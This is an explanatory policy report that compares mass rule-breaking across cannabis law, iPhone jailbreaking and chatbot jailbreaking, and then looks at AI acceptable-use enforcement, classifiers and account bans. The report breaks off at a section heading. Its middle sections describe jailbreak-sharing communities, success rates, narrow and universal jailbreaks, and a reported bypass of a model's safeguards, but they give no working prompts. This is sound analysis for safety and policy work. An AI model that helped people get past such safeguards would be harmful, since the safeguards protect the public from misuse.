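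Illegal sellers have several advantages. They do not pay the state's 15% excise tax or the cost of licences and testing, and more than half of California's cities and counties do not allow cannabis shops. Spotify drew people away from music piracy by being free and more convenient, whereas legal cannabis is often more expensive than illegal cannabis and, in many towns, harder to get. The 2016 law also reduced most penalties for unlicensed growing and selling. Most of the unlicensed crop presumably leaves California, since it is far more than Californians consume. Demand from states that still ban the drug helps keep California's illegal farms in business, and federal law prevents licensed farms from competing for those customers.

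### Federal law in late 2026

In 1970, Congress put marijuana in Schedule I, the strictest of the Controlled Substances Act's five schedules. Drugs in that schedule have no accepted medical use under federal law, so nobody can lawfully possess them outside approved research.

On 23 April 2026 the Justice Department moved two categories of marijuana to Schedule III, which allows medical use: products approved by the Food and Drug Administration and marijuana covered by a state medical licence. The second category matters much more in practice. A state-licensed medical business can now comply with the Act if it registers with the DEA, and a patient with a suitable state certificate can lawfully possess what it sells. The tax rule that stops anyone trafficking in Schedule I or II drugs from deducting ordinary expenses such as rent also no longer applies to these businesses. On 5 November 2026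 CRB Monitor News reported that the DEA had approved more than 900 medical dispensaries.

Recreational cannabis is still in Schedule I. Growing, selling or possessing it is a federal crime in all 50 states, including those that license cannabis shops. Mandatory minimum sentences for large quantities have not changed. Even medical cannabis businesses may be breaking a different federal law, because the FDA has not approved cannabis itself as a drug.

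The government is separately considering whether to move all marijuana to Schedule III. A DEA hearing on the question began on 29 June. NORML's *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026) notes that the agency allowed only opponents of the change to participate. Angell's *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (2026) reports that the two sides had filed their final briefs by 6 November and that the judge had not yet made a recommendation. Cannabis companies had also sued the DEA over the requirements attached to the April order, and Angell's *DEA pushes back on cannabis biz lawsuits over rescheduling rules* (2026) reports that the agency was contesting those suits later in November.

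A complete move to Schedule III would reduce some penalties and extend the tax relief to recreational shops, but it would not make recreational cannabis legal. A Californian who buys a joint at a licensed shop would still be committing a federal crime and would still have almost no chance of being prosecuted.

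## Jailbreaking phones and chatbots

Jailbreaking a phone means removing the maker's restrictions, and jailbreaking an AI model means getting it to produce something its provider meant to block. In both cases a few skilled people find a method and many others copy it. Most people who broke the cannabis laws wanted the drug, but many people who jailbreak a phone or a chatbot enjoy getting past a restriction, and some do it for no other reason.

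### iPhones

The first iPhone went on sale in 2007 without third-party apps or, according to Cult of Mac, even a game. Before Apple opened its App Store, the programmer Jay Freeman created Cydia, an unofficial source of software for jailbroken phones. It offered features that Apple had not built and, later, apps that Apple had rejected.

ABC News' *Apple App Store's New Rival* reported in March 2009 that, by some estimates, more than 1.5 million iPhones had been jailbroken, although jailbreaking voided the warranty. Freeman, Cydia's creator, later estimated that more than half of early iPhone customers had jailbroken their phones and that 4.5 million people a week were searching for apps in 2010, according to MacRumors' *Unauthorized App Store Cydia Sues Apple for Anticompetitive Behavior* (2020). He had some reason to choose high figures because Cydia was suing Apple. By 2013 Cydia had about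 23 million users a month, which Business Insider's *The Latest Jailbreak Statistics Are Jaw-Dropping* put at slightly under 5% of the 500 million devices Apple had sold. More people were apparently jailbreaking by then, but they made up a smaller share of Apple's customers.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 makes it illegal in the United States to get around a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, which can include the software on a phone. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses that do not infringe copyright. The U.S. Copyright Office (2010) announced six exemptions that took effect on 27 July 2010. One of them, quoted in MacStories' *Library of Congress Adds DMCA Exception for Jailbreaking and Rooting*, let people jailbreak a phone solely to make lawfully obtained apps work on it. It did not require Apple to make jailbreaking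 possible. The exemption depended on whether the use was lawful, not on how many people were already jailbreaking their phones.

These exemptions are temporary. In the 2024 round, the Register of Copyrights recommended renewing every exemption for which someone had filed a renewal petition, according to the law firm Finnegan. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* asks the Copyright Office to renew the exemption for mobile devices in the next round.

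By then few people were using it. In *The Life, Death, and Legacy of iPhone Jailbreaking*, a 2017 history by Lorenzo Franceschi-Bicchierai and Brian Merchant, Freeman recalls that a jailbreak used to work for months, whereas Apple was now fixing public ones immediately. He had stopped recommending the practice because it made phones easier to hack and gave owners little in return. Apple had built the jailbreakers' best ideas into its own software. As users left, developers had less reason to write for jailbroken phones, which gave the remaining users less reason to stay. A full jailbreak also now required several security flaws, and the people who could find them were selling them for large sums or taking jobs at security firms and Apple.

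About ten years after launching Cydia, Freeman closed its purchasing system. Cydia had once made millions of dollars a year, but Gizmodo reported that he was now paying for its hosting himself. In 2025 the specialist blog iDownloadBlog published *jailbreaking iPhones is officially a thing of the past*, which attributes the decline of jailbreaking to tighter security and better official software.

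Apple did both at once, so it is hard to say which mattered more. Fear of the law probably mattered little, since jailbreaking a phone to run lawful apps was legal in the United States throughout the decline. Apple was in a stronger position than the record companies had been with file sharing. It could offer a better product, as Spotify did, and it also made the device and wrote the updates.

### Sharing prompts

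Finding a way to jailbreak a phone takes specialised knowledge. Many more people can look for ways to jailbreak a chatbot, because they can experiment in ordinary language. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, users began posting screenshots of jailbreaks on Twitter and Reddit.

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people that December and January, starting with those most active in the online discussions. They included professors, an artist and someone who managed inventory at a cannabis farm. Most jailbroke chatbots mainly out of curiosity or for fun, and many were also worried about what might happen if nobody tested these systems openly. Social recognition mattered too. One interviewee had got ChatGPT to write a comic poem and said about 100,000 people had seen their tweet of it. Another thought the scene consisted of perhaps a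 dozen active people on Twitter, who adopted and altered each other's ideas.

A year later the group was larger, but it still had a small core. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts (a prompt is the text a user gives a model) from Reddit, Discord, websites and public datasets. The prompts came from 803 accounts, 79% of which had shared a jailbreak prompt only once. Only 28 accounts worked on prompts for more than 100 days, and the most prolific shared 36.

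Many more people read jailbreak prompts than wrote them. One Reddit forum devoted to jailbreaking ChatGPT gained 12,800 members in six months. JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 to 2024, let users vote on prompts and displayed the most popular ones near the top (*JailbreaksOverTime*, 2025), where a newcomer could copy them.

Most prompts did not spread far. Shen and colleagues grouped the prompts into 131 families by similar wording. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts, and these circulated for 42 days on average. The 11 larger families circulated for 208 days on average, probably because people kept copying and varying the prompts that worked.

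### How common attempts are

Counts of published prompts leave out people who use those prompts without publishing any, and people who improvise. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least once a week. In summer 2024, 114 of them said they had tried once to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused, and 117 said they had tried several times, together about a quarter of the sample. In a larger screening survey, 36% of adults were weekly users, so perhaps one in ten British adults had tried it.

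Those respondents were about equally likely to mention entertainment, testing the chatbot's limits and wanting specific information. But this definition of jailbreaking is very broad. It includes failed attempts, as well as cases where a chatbot would not describe a gory scene for a book or where the user thought it had misread a harmless request.

Conversation logs suggest a lower rate, though they measure something different. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) classified about 110,000 of 2.2 million conversations, or 5%, as jailbreak attempts. It based this on whether the user's messages were toxic, so it counted people who were merely abusive and missed polite requests for dangerous information. Some of the logs came from hacking events where people gathered to attack the models. The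 changes over time may be more informative. In the largest set of dated conversations, the models' replies became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly remained so, while users' messages stayed about as toxic as before.

More recent research mainly examines whether shared methods work, rather than how many people try them. *PrompTrend* (2025) found that 43% of the jailbreaks it tracked had first appeared on Discord. Those from Discord succeeded in only 2.8% of tests, and those from Reddit in 2.1%. Success rates like these depend heavily on how researchers judge the replies. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues tested eight attacks on three open-weight models. One kind of attack averaged a 96.0% success rate when they checked the replies for keywords, but only 2.7% when they had another AI model assess them.

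People on cybercrime forums have stronger motives than curiosity, and they also seem to find jailbreaking harder than before. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, analysed nearly 98,000 forum threads from November 2022 to December 2025 and read more than 3,000 of them closely. Forum users had some early success, but from late 2024 they struggled to find methods, and those they found usually stopped working within a week. In a further sample up to July 2026, jailbreaking was still a major concern on the forums, and the methods had become more elaborate.

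### Who controls the software

A phone's owner can refuse an update, so someone with a working jailbreak could keep it for as long as they were willing to do without Apple's latest features and security fixes. The provider of a hosted model can change its safeguards for every user at once and can see attempts to bypass them. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, 71% of the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested worked less than 10% of the time, but altered versions of the most effective prompts often still worked.

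Jailbreaking an open-weight model is more like jailbreaking a phone, because a jailbreak that works on a downloaded copy will keep working on it and the developer cannot see anyone using it. Hughes and colleagues found forum users turning to such models for this reason. These users got reliable jailbreaks, but the models were slower, generally much less useful, and did not improve. Phone owners who refused updates accepted a similar trade-off. Users give up less as open-weight models get better.

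Apple also reduced demand for jailbreaks by offering what people wanted, but AI providers can only partly do the same. If chatbots stopped refusing to write gory scenes for novelists, some of the attempts in the British survey would disappear. But a provider cannot officially offer help with cyberattacks, and to block those requests reliably, it may have to refuse some harmless ones.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

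A *narrow jailbreak* unblocks a specific forbidden behaviour in specific circumstances, while a *universal jailbreak* unblocks a wide range of forbidden tasks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), about its Claude Fable 5 model, also describes minor jailbreaks, which only unblock probably harmless requests that the company refuses as a precaution.

Suppose a criminal project has ten steps, and the model refuses to help with each of them. Someone relying on narrow jailbreaks might need ten of them, and would get stuck if the provider fixed any one. A universal jailbreak could cover all ten steps. If its discoverer posts it online, thousands of people with different aims can use it the same day, including people who could never have found it themselves. Even many narrow jailbreaks would not enable such widespread use if their discoverers kept them private.

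Anthropic's proposed scale for the severity of jailbreaks takes into account how many tasks a method works for, how easily other people can obtain it, how much effort it takes to use, and how much it adds to what existing tools can do.

Sharing a jailbreak for a hosted model also makes the provider more likely to find and fix it, because the provider can read public forums. Shen and colleagues found Discord users asking others not to post prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. One family of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. The most dangerous case may therefore be a universal jailbreak that a small, capable group keeps secret. Users of an open-weight model don't have this reason for secrecy, since the developer cannot fix their copies.

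According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the company, governments and outside organisations had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before its release in June 2026, and no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic still thought people would probably find one eventually, and it suspected that no provider could currently prevent every narrow jailbreak. It aimed to keep jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce.

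### Publicity and harm

A jailbreak can get a lot of attention without enabling much harm. The US government restricted access to Fable 5 that June after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic, several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Within three weeks the company had trained a new filter that blocked the method more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

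Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the incident. Still, it was right to compare Fable 5 with other available tools, because a jailbreak adds little danger if it only gives people what they could easily get elsewhere.

The press and security companies also gave much attention to "Dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertised to criminals as jailbroken. Hughes and colleagues found plenty of interest in these products but no significant evidence that beginners had succeeded with them. The apparent developers of one admitted that anyone could get similar results by jailbreaking ChatGPT. More experienced programmers mostly wanted ordinary coding help, which does not require a jailbreak. This evidence is limited because successful criminals may not post about their methods, and the study did not focus on organised crime groups or governments.

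### Jailbreaking as security research

Inie and colleagues concluded that their interviewees were doing a form of security testing, without malice. They acknowledge that interviewees were unlikely to confess to anything illegal. But the examples people posted publicly were useful to model developers, who urgently needed help finding weaknesses, and even some professional testers built their first set of methods from Twitter posts. One interviewee wanted to show that OpenAI did not have its models under control. If only a company could test its own safeguards, the public would find it hard to judge its claims about them.

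The main objection to publishing a jailbreaking method is that it also helps people who want to misuse it. Creo and colleagues worry especially about academics publishing attacks more sophisticated than anything ordinary users come up with. Researchers can avoid much of this risk with a hosted model by telling the provider before publishing. Anthropic, for example, set up a programme for reporting possible jailbreaks of Fable 5. Telling the developer of an open-weight model protects only future versions.

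American copyright law gives phone owners a clearer right to jailbreak than it gives AI researchers. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes an official who said that the proposed exemption fell outside the section of the law that covers technical locks, and that the refusal was not a judgement on the research itself. People who test a hosted chatbot therefore depend largely on the provider's permission, whereas a federal rule permits jailbreaking an iPhone to run a lawful app.

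## Does mass noncompliance show that a rule should go?

People have called many widely broken rules futile, as the Cato Institute did the encryption controls, usually in a sentence or two. Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. Many people already have the capability that the rule is meant to restrict.
2. Each violation is cheap and hard to see.
3. No control point remains.
4. Neither the violators nor the enforcers think that breaking the rule is wrong.
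5. Nobody can increase enforcement at an acceptable cost.

   So the rule will not change behaviour.

6. Legislators should drop a rule that does not change behaviour.

   So they should drop this one.

If the first five premises were all true of a rule, it would probably have failed or be about to fail. Even then it might have some effect for a while, as Sweden's 2009 copyright law did before anybody had been punished under it. But the premises are matters of degree, and people who make the argument tend to prove the first two, which are easy, and assume the rest.

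### Capability and visibility

Most people who could break a rule don't bother. In the mid-1990s anyone with an internet connection and some patience could get PGP, yet American products with weak keys still dominated world markets. A capability can also go out of date. Old iPhone jailbreaks became less useful with each new version of Apple's software, so losing control of this year's version of a technology does not always mean losing control of next year's. Premise 1 counts more against a rule when the old version stays good enough, as with a song copied in 2003.

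Premise 2 does not distinguish the violation from its consequences. Police seldom see a driver drinking, but they can breath-test the drivers after a crash. A forged banknote may pass through several hands before a bank examines it, but the bank then knows that somebody has committed a crime. Waiting for the harm to appear is reasonable only if someone can trace it to a culprit and society can tolerate it happening first.

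### Control points can come back

Premise 3 was false of music in 1999, mostly true by 2005, and mostly false again once listeners had moved to streaming. Even where anyone can write or copy the forbidden software, a rule can be enforced through the companies that host websites, process payments or run app stores. A programmer can publish a tool anonymously, but someone who wants to earn a living from it needs a way to take payments, and someone who wants to reach ordinary phone users generally needs Apple or Google to list the app. These companies can act quickly because they can drop a customer without proving anything in court, but this also means that no judge checks whether they have dropped the right people.

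Such companies mainly affect how convenient and profitable a violation is. The Pirate Bay was back online within days after police seized its servers in 2006, and nobody needs a host or a payment firm to use a file already on their disk. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, notes that export controls have historically worked far less well on software and data than on physical goods. Once a digital product has spread, the best remaining control point may be a physical object that people need in order to use it.

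The first two premises look true of banknote copying, for example, because scanners and printers are common in homes and offices, and trying to copy a note costs almost nothing and happens in private. In May 2000 the central bank governors of the G10, a group of rich countries, authorised work on a technical response. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group developed a system that stops computers and imaging tools from capturing or reproducing a protected note, and several leading hardware and software makers adopted it voluntarily. The system does not track users, and in countries where it restricts copying, people with a lawful reason to reproduce a note can get images from the authorities.

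Currency News' *Counterfeit Corner* (2024) reports that the authorities withdrew 467,000 counterfeit euro notes in 2023, one of the lowest levels relative to the number in circulation since euro notes appeared in 2002. A ban on counterfeiting can therefore survive even when a great many people own a machine that could copy money if copy-blocking didn't prevent it. The figure doesn't show how much the copy-blocking contributed, because notes have other security features and some forgers use better equipment than a home printer.

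The conditions were unusually favourable, though. A banknote has a fixed design that software can recognise, and manufacturers lose few sales by blocking it. Hardly anyone defends forgery either, since whoever accepts a fake note bears the loss. Recognising a harmful request to an AI model is much harder, because a criminal and a security researcher may type the same words.

### Tax on wages and tax on everything else

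American income tax is a good test of premises 4 and 5. Many people resent paying it, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) cannot audit most returns. Yet according to the IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024), taxpayers paid 85% of all their federal taxes voluntarily and on time. The other 15% came to $696 billion. For individual income tax, compliance depended heavily on who else reported the income to the IRS.

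| Type of income | Share misreported |
|---|---|
| Employer reports it and withholds the tax, as with wages | 1% |
| Somebody else reports it, but nobody withholds the tax | 6% |
| Little or no reporting, as with many small businesses | 55% |

The same agency enforces the law in all three rows, and a difference in honesty between wage earners and shopkeepers presumably doesn't explain a 55-fold gap. Some people may choose self-employment partly because it makes income easier to hide, so the table could exaggerate the effect of reporting and withholding. But that choice is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

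Withholding makes premise 4 nearly irrelevant. An employee may think that income tax is theft, but the employer has already sent the money to the government. Withholding also changes what premise 5 means, because the government can get very high compliance without inspecting every worker. Most tax is collected before the IRS pursues any particular taxpayer. For 2022, the IRS expected enforcement and other late payments to bring in another $90 billion, only about 2% of the tax owed.

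These percentages come from audits for tax years 2014 to 2016, adjusted for evasion the auditors missed, and the 2022 projection generally assumes that people's reporting behaviour had not changed since. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (2026) confirmed that no newer estimate was available. The $606 billion is the tax the IRS never expects to collect. Barry Johnson, in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, warns that the delay makes it harder to tell how recent staffing changes have affected compliance.

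Tax receipts are a poor substitute for that estimate. Cohn (2026), in *IRS tax revenue reaches record high, but enforcement fell*, reports that taxpayers paid $5.3 trillion in fiscal year 2025, 13.2% more than two years earlier. We would expect this if withholding accounts for most compliance. But the figures are not adjusted for inflation, a growing economy raises revenue anyway, and people may take years to notice that audits are less likely.

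Income with little or no third-party reporting accounts for $179 billion of the 2022 tax gap. A roofer paid in cash by householders has no employer to withhold the tax, so the government has no cheap way to collect it as it does from wages. Few people would conclude that Congress should stop taxing such income. The government still collects tax on the part that earners declare, and an exemption would give other people a reason to be paid the same way.

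### How drink-driving became shameful

Premise 4 can also become false after a law has been widely broken for years. Britain set its first legal alcohol limit for drivers in 1967. The Department for Transport's *THINK! 50th Anniversary Drink Drive Campaign* (2014) reports that more than half of male drivers still admitted to drink-driving in 1979. In The Independent's *Drink-driving 2014 Christmas campaign* (2014), a man who had patrolled the roads before Christmas in the early years said that drivers he caught showed no shame and "just thought they were unlucky". In 2014, 91% of 2,000 people surveyed agreed that drink-driving was unacceptable, and 92% said they would be ashamed if the police caught them.

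Behaviour changed as well, but less than the most quoted figures suggest. The Department for Transport (2017) counted 1,640 drink-drive deaths in 1979, and *Reported road casualties in Great Britain, drink-drive collisions* (2026) estimates that there were about 220 in 2024. If drink-drive deaths had fallen only as fast as other road deaths, there would have been nearly 500 in 2024. The law, the campaigns and the change in attitudes may therefore have cut the 2024 figure to less than half of what it would otherwise have been. The rest of the fall since 1979 would then be due to seat belts, safer cars and other changes that also protect sober drivers.

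The share of road deaths caused by collisions involving a driver over the limit fell from 26% in 1979 to 15% in 1989, and has stayed between 12% and 18% since. Evidential breath testing, which let police use a breath reading as proof, began in 1983. According to *Drink Drive IPA Paper 2012* (2012), a history that sets out to credit the government's advertising, the campaigns of 1979 to 1987 concentrated on making the risk seem greater, and later ones on what other people would think. Fear of getting caught probably deterred drivers first, and shame later. Shame may have kept drink-driving from rising again once drivers got used to the fear, though the casualty figures can't confirm that.

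Breath tests made drink-driving laws easier to enforce, at a burden the public would accept. Before that, in 1979, someone applying the six premises could have made a respectable case for giving up on those laws, and premise 5 would have been the mistake. Anyone with a car and a drink could break the law, police rarely saw it happen, there was no control point, and offenders felt little guilt. Enforcement does not reliably create a norm, however. American police arrested cannabis users for decades while the public became more tolerant of the drug. Part of the difference is probably that drink-driving has victims whom a campaign can show on television.

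### What a leaky rule can still do

Premise 6 sounds like common sense, and the usual reply is that a widely broken rule can still delay an activity or make it more expensive. The encryption controls kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products for years, and the cannabis ban seems to have kept the price high. Strictly speaking, this reply is an objection to the earlier step of the argument, because a rule that delays something or raises its price has changed behaviour, even if a count of violators doesn't show it.

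A rule that has no effect on most people may still be useful in two ways. It can support civil claims. Copyright law failed to stop millions of people from sharing music, but it let the record labels win a settlement from LimeWire and gave them leverage over YouTube and Spotify. Repealing it because listeners ignored it would also have freed companies that had to obey it. A rule can also state a norm that people do not yet follow, as the drink-driving limit did. This second defence needs limits, since almost any useless law might turn out to be ahead of its time. It is more convincing when the conduct hurts somebody and there is some sign that attitudes are changing.

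Keeping a rule that most people break also does harm. When nearly everyone is guilty, police can choose whom to punish, as they did when they disproportionately arrested Black Americans for cannabis. People who are breaking one law may stop reporting more serious crimes. The weak encryption keys that engineers built to satisfy the export controls endangered web users 15 years later. A better version of premise 6 would compare these harms with whatever the rule still achieves. It would also consider alternatives to repeal, such as replacing arrest with a fine or moving the duty from users to companies.

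### Famous failures

The best-known cases of mass noncompliance are known because the rules failed, which makes failure look more common than it is. Suppose that 100 rules come under pressure from a new technology and 20 of them collapse. If historians write about 15 of the collapses and only three of the 80 rules that held, readers will see failure in 15 of 18 cases, or 83%, when the true rate is 20%. For example, the software that stops printers from copying banknotes rarely comes up in arguments about whether governments can control technology, perhaps because most people have never tried to copy a banknote and noticed it.

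The bias also affects which rules count as examples. Where withholding or a similar control point works, mass noncompliance never develops, so nobody lists taxes on wages as an example alongside Napster. Legislators may also never pass a rule they expect everyone to break, which would bias the sample in the opposite direction.

Banknotes, tax and drink-driving are no more representative, since this report includes them because their rules worked fairly well. We can't use either set of examples to estimate how often widely broken rules fail. The examples can show that a large number of potential violators is not enough to make a rule fail, and they suggest what other factors to look for.

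### Two rules with the same compliance rate

Suppose two rules each apply to a million people, and 99.9% obey, so each rule has 1,000 violators. Each violation of the first rule does £100 of damage. Each violation of the second has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe so bad that the rule exists solely to prevent even one.

| Compliance | Violators | Damage under the first rule | Chance of catastrophe under the second |
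|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000,000 | £100 million | almost 100% |
| 99% | 10,000 | £1 million | 99.995% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | £100,000 | 63% |
| 99.99% | 100 | £10,000 | 10% |
| 99.999% | 10 | £1,000 | 1% |

At 99.9% compliance, the first rule works well, since it has prevented all but a thousandth of the damage. The second is still more likely than not to fail, because nearly all its benefit comes from the last few thousand people to obey it and almost none from the first 990,000.

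This depends on the numbers. If the chance of catastrophe per violation were one in a million, 99.9% compliance would reduce the overall risk from 63% to 0.1%, which might be good enough. It also depends on one catastrophe being as bad as several. If the damage added up, the second rule would prevent 99.9% of it, just like the first. The encryption controls were at the other extreme, because a single export of PGP was enough to make it available everywhere.

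The calculation also treats violators as interchangeable, which makes the second rule look more effective than it is. People who want to cause a catastrophe are less likely than others to be among the 99.9% who obey. A survey could therefore find excellent compliance even if the rule had little effect on the few people it is most important to stop.

A compliance rate alone therefore doesn't prove that a rule is adequate or useless. The second rule's failure doesn't mean that legislators should drop it, since removing it would make catastrophe almost certain. They need stricter control over the few people or firms whose compliance matters most, or some way to limit the damage when someone breaks the rule.

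### Defending against the harm instead

*Downstream defences* mainly aim to limit the damage to society when a technology is misused, instead of trying to keep the technology from people. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable AI models to remain widely available, so they argue for a broad range of defences. Making the models themselves behave well is only one part of that range, and they call societal resilience the most neglected part.

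Many researchers who trust restrictions more have moved in the same direction. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) made resilience a separate research priority because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. They say prevention is especially inadequate for open-weight models, since releasing the weights is irreversible and users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. Their suggestions include fixing software vulnerabilities faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

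DNA screening is also a restriction, but it applies at a point that is easier to control. *Small models, big threats* (2026) points out that someone who gets a model to design a virus still needs a laboratory to make it. The firms that can supply the materials are far fewer than the millions of people who might be able to ask for the design, so a government that has lost control of the software can still regulate those firms.

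The same paper also gives a strong reason not to rely on defence alone. Designing and releasing a biological weapon may be much easier than producing a vaccine and getting it to a whole population, even if the defenders have far more computing power. Noncompliance can also weaken downstream defences. A software patch protects only those who install it, and one DNA supplier that skips the checks may be enough for an attacker.

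There is also little evidence yet about which defences work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that many are at an early stage or have not been systematically evaluated. It adds that AI developers have limited incentives to fund them, because other people bear much of the harm from misuse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says defences help only if they improve faster than open-weight models do and faster than attackers get hold of those models.

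Leaky restrictions can give defenders time to prepare. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If a restriction on a closed model holds for most of that time, defenders can use the model to find and fix weaknesses before everyone has something similar. Kapoor and colleagues, who object to preserving the status quo for its own sake, agree that slowing change can provide valuable time. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight policy, argues that preparation should reinforce attempts to govern AI at the source, not replace them. That seems right, provided someone uses the delay to prepare, since otherwise it only postpones the harm.

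### Scoring the historical cases

None of the four historical cases fully satisfies the first five premises, though file sharing came close. The scores below are rough judgements about the period when each rule was under the most pressure.

| Premise | File sharing, 2003–2008 | Encryption exports, 1991–2000 | Cannabis, 1970s–2012 | iPhone jailbreaking, 2007–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Many people have the capability | Yes | Yes, if they looked for it | Yes | Partly: most relied on methods that a few experts found |
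| 2. Violations are cheap and hard to see | Partly: cheap, but investigators could trace some users | Partly: true of posting code, not of selling products | Partly: easy to hide at home, harder on the street | Partly: cheap, but Apple could study public methods |
| 3. No control point remains | Mostly true | True of free software, false of large companies | True until states licensed shops | False |
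| 4. Violators and enforcers see no wrong | True of many users, false of enforcers | True of many researchers, false of officials | Mostly false at first, truer later | True of users, false of Apple |
| 5. More enforcement costs too much | True against individuals, false against companies | Increasingly true, as exporters lost sales | False for decades, then true politically | False: Apple could update its software |
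| What happened | The law stayed, and many listeners moved to licensed streaming | The government dropped most of the controls | States began to legalise, but the federal ban stayed | The restrictions stayed, and jailbreaking declined |

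## Acceptable-use policies and access orders for hosted models

Hosted models have a central point of control, which music distribution lost after Napster. This should make acceptable-use policies among the easiest AI rules to enforce. But although Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, some of the people it most wanted to exclude returned within days.

### What the contracts forbid

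Enforcement starts with a contract, which for individual Claude users is Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). Anthropic's current acceptable-use policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, and OpenAI's took effect eight days later. Anthropic's policy also covers people who use Claude inside another company's product, many of whom have presumably never seen it.

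Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) mostly overlap on the most serious harms. Both forbid developing weapons, attacking computer systems, committing fraud and sexually exploiting children. They differ more on sex, politics and police work.

| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | Forbidden without authorisation | Forbidden, along with unsolicited safety testing |
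| Training another model on the outputs | Forbidden without authorisation | Forbidden if the model is meant to replace OpenAI's |
| Reselling access | Forbidden through unauthorised means | Requires approval |
| Sexually explicit content | Forbidden | Forbidden in some cases, such as non-consensual content |
| Political campaigning | Forbidden if deceptive | Forbidden |
| Police work | Forbidden for decisions such as whom to investigate or arrest | Requires approval |
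| Decisions about jobs, credit or housing | A qualified person must review them | No high-stakes automation without human review |

Both companies can make exceptions. Anthropic may agree to different terms with a government, and OpenAI may approve a particular partner for a use it otherwise forbids.

Users probably break some of these rules on a huge scale. OpenAI forbids academic dishonesty, and Anthropic forbids submitting AI-assisted work without permission or attribution. But a request for an essay on the causes of the First World War looks the same whether or not a student plans to hand it in. Providers can therefore do little to enforce such rules, though schools have some chance of doing so.

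### How a provider responds to a forbidden request

If someone asks Claude Fable 5 to help break into a company's network, the model may refuse, because Anthropic trains its models to decline dangerous requests.

If Fable 5 doesn't refuse a request, a *classifier* may intervene. This smaller AI system checks requests and replies for signs of harm. When it detects a forbidden request, it stops Fable 5 from answering, and the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic also has its classifiers block some probably harmless requests as a "safety margin", so a request that narrowly gets past them is likely to be harmless.

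The provider can't treat everyone it blocks as an offender. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users send 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are dangerous. A classifier that blocks 99% of the dangerous requests and 0.5% of the harmless ones will block 990 dangerous requests and about 500,000 harmless ones. Banning everyone who sent a blocked request would mostly punish innocent people. Anthropic's policy accordingly states that a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

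Account review looks for patterns across many requests, often after the model has answered them. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it can warn the user, slow or limit their access, or suspend or close the account. Users can appeal a ban.

The last step is to report users to the authorities. Both companies report child sexual abuse material to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). OpenAI says it reports requests for such material as well as uploads, and immediately bans the accounts. Anthropic also shares intelligence with the authorities about some of the hackers and fraudsters it finds. These reports can expose users to prosecution, which is much more serious than losing an account.

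### The latest figures

Anthropic (2026) banned almost eight times as many accounts in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | – |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 |

The number of bans is a poor measure of how many people misused Claude. One reseller can hold thousands of accounts, and people can lose an account for using Claude in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it, even if they only wanted help with a spreadsheet. The count may also have come to include more kinds of violation. Anthropic (2025) mentioned only usage policy violations, whereas Anthropic (2026), which covers the second half of 2025, also mentioned violations of its terms of service and regional restrictions.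 That could explain some of the first increase but not the second.

The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to about 11%. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or it may have become more willing to admit them. Successful appeals still amount to only 0.4% of bans, but the true error rate could be higher because some people who are wrongly banned don't appeal.

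OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page records 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, compared with 15,079 from Anthropic. The companies have different products and numbers of users, so the gap doesn't show which of them enforces its rules better. Of Anthropic's reports, 12,614 came from *hash matching*, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known images. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that detects new material.

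### Cheap replacement accounts

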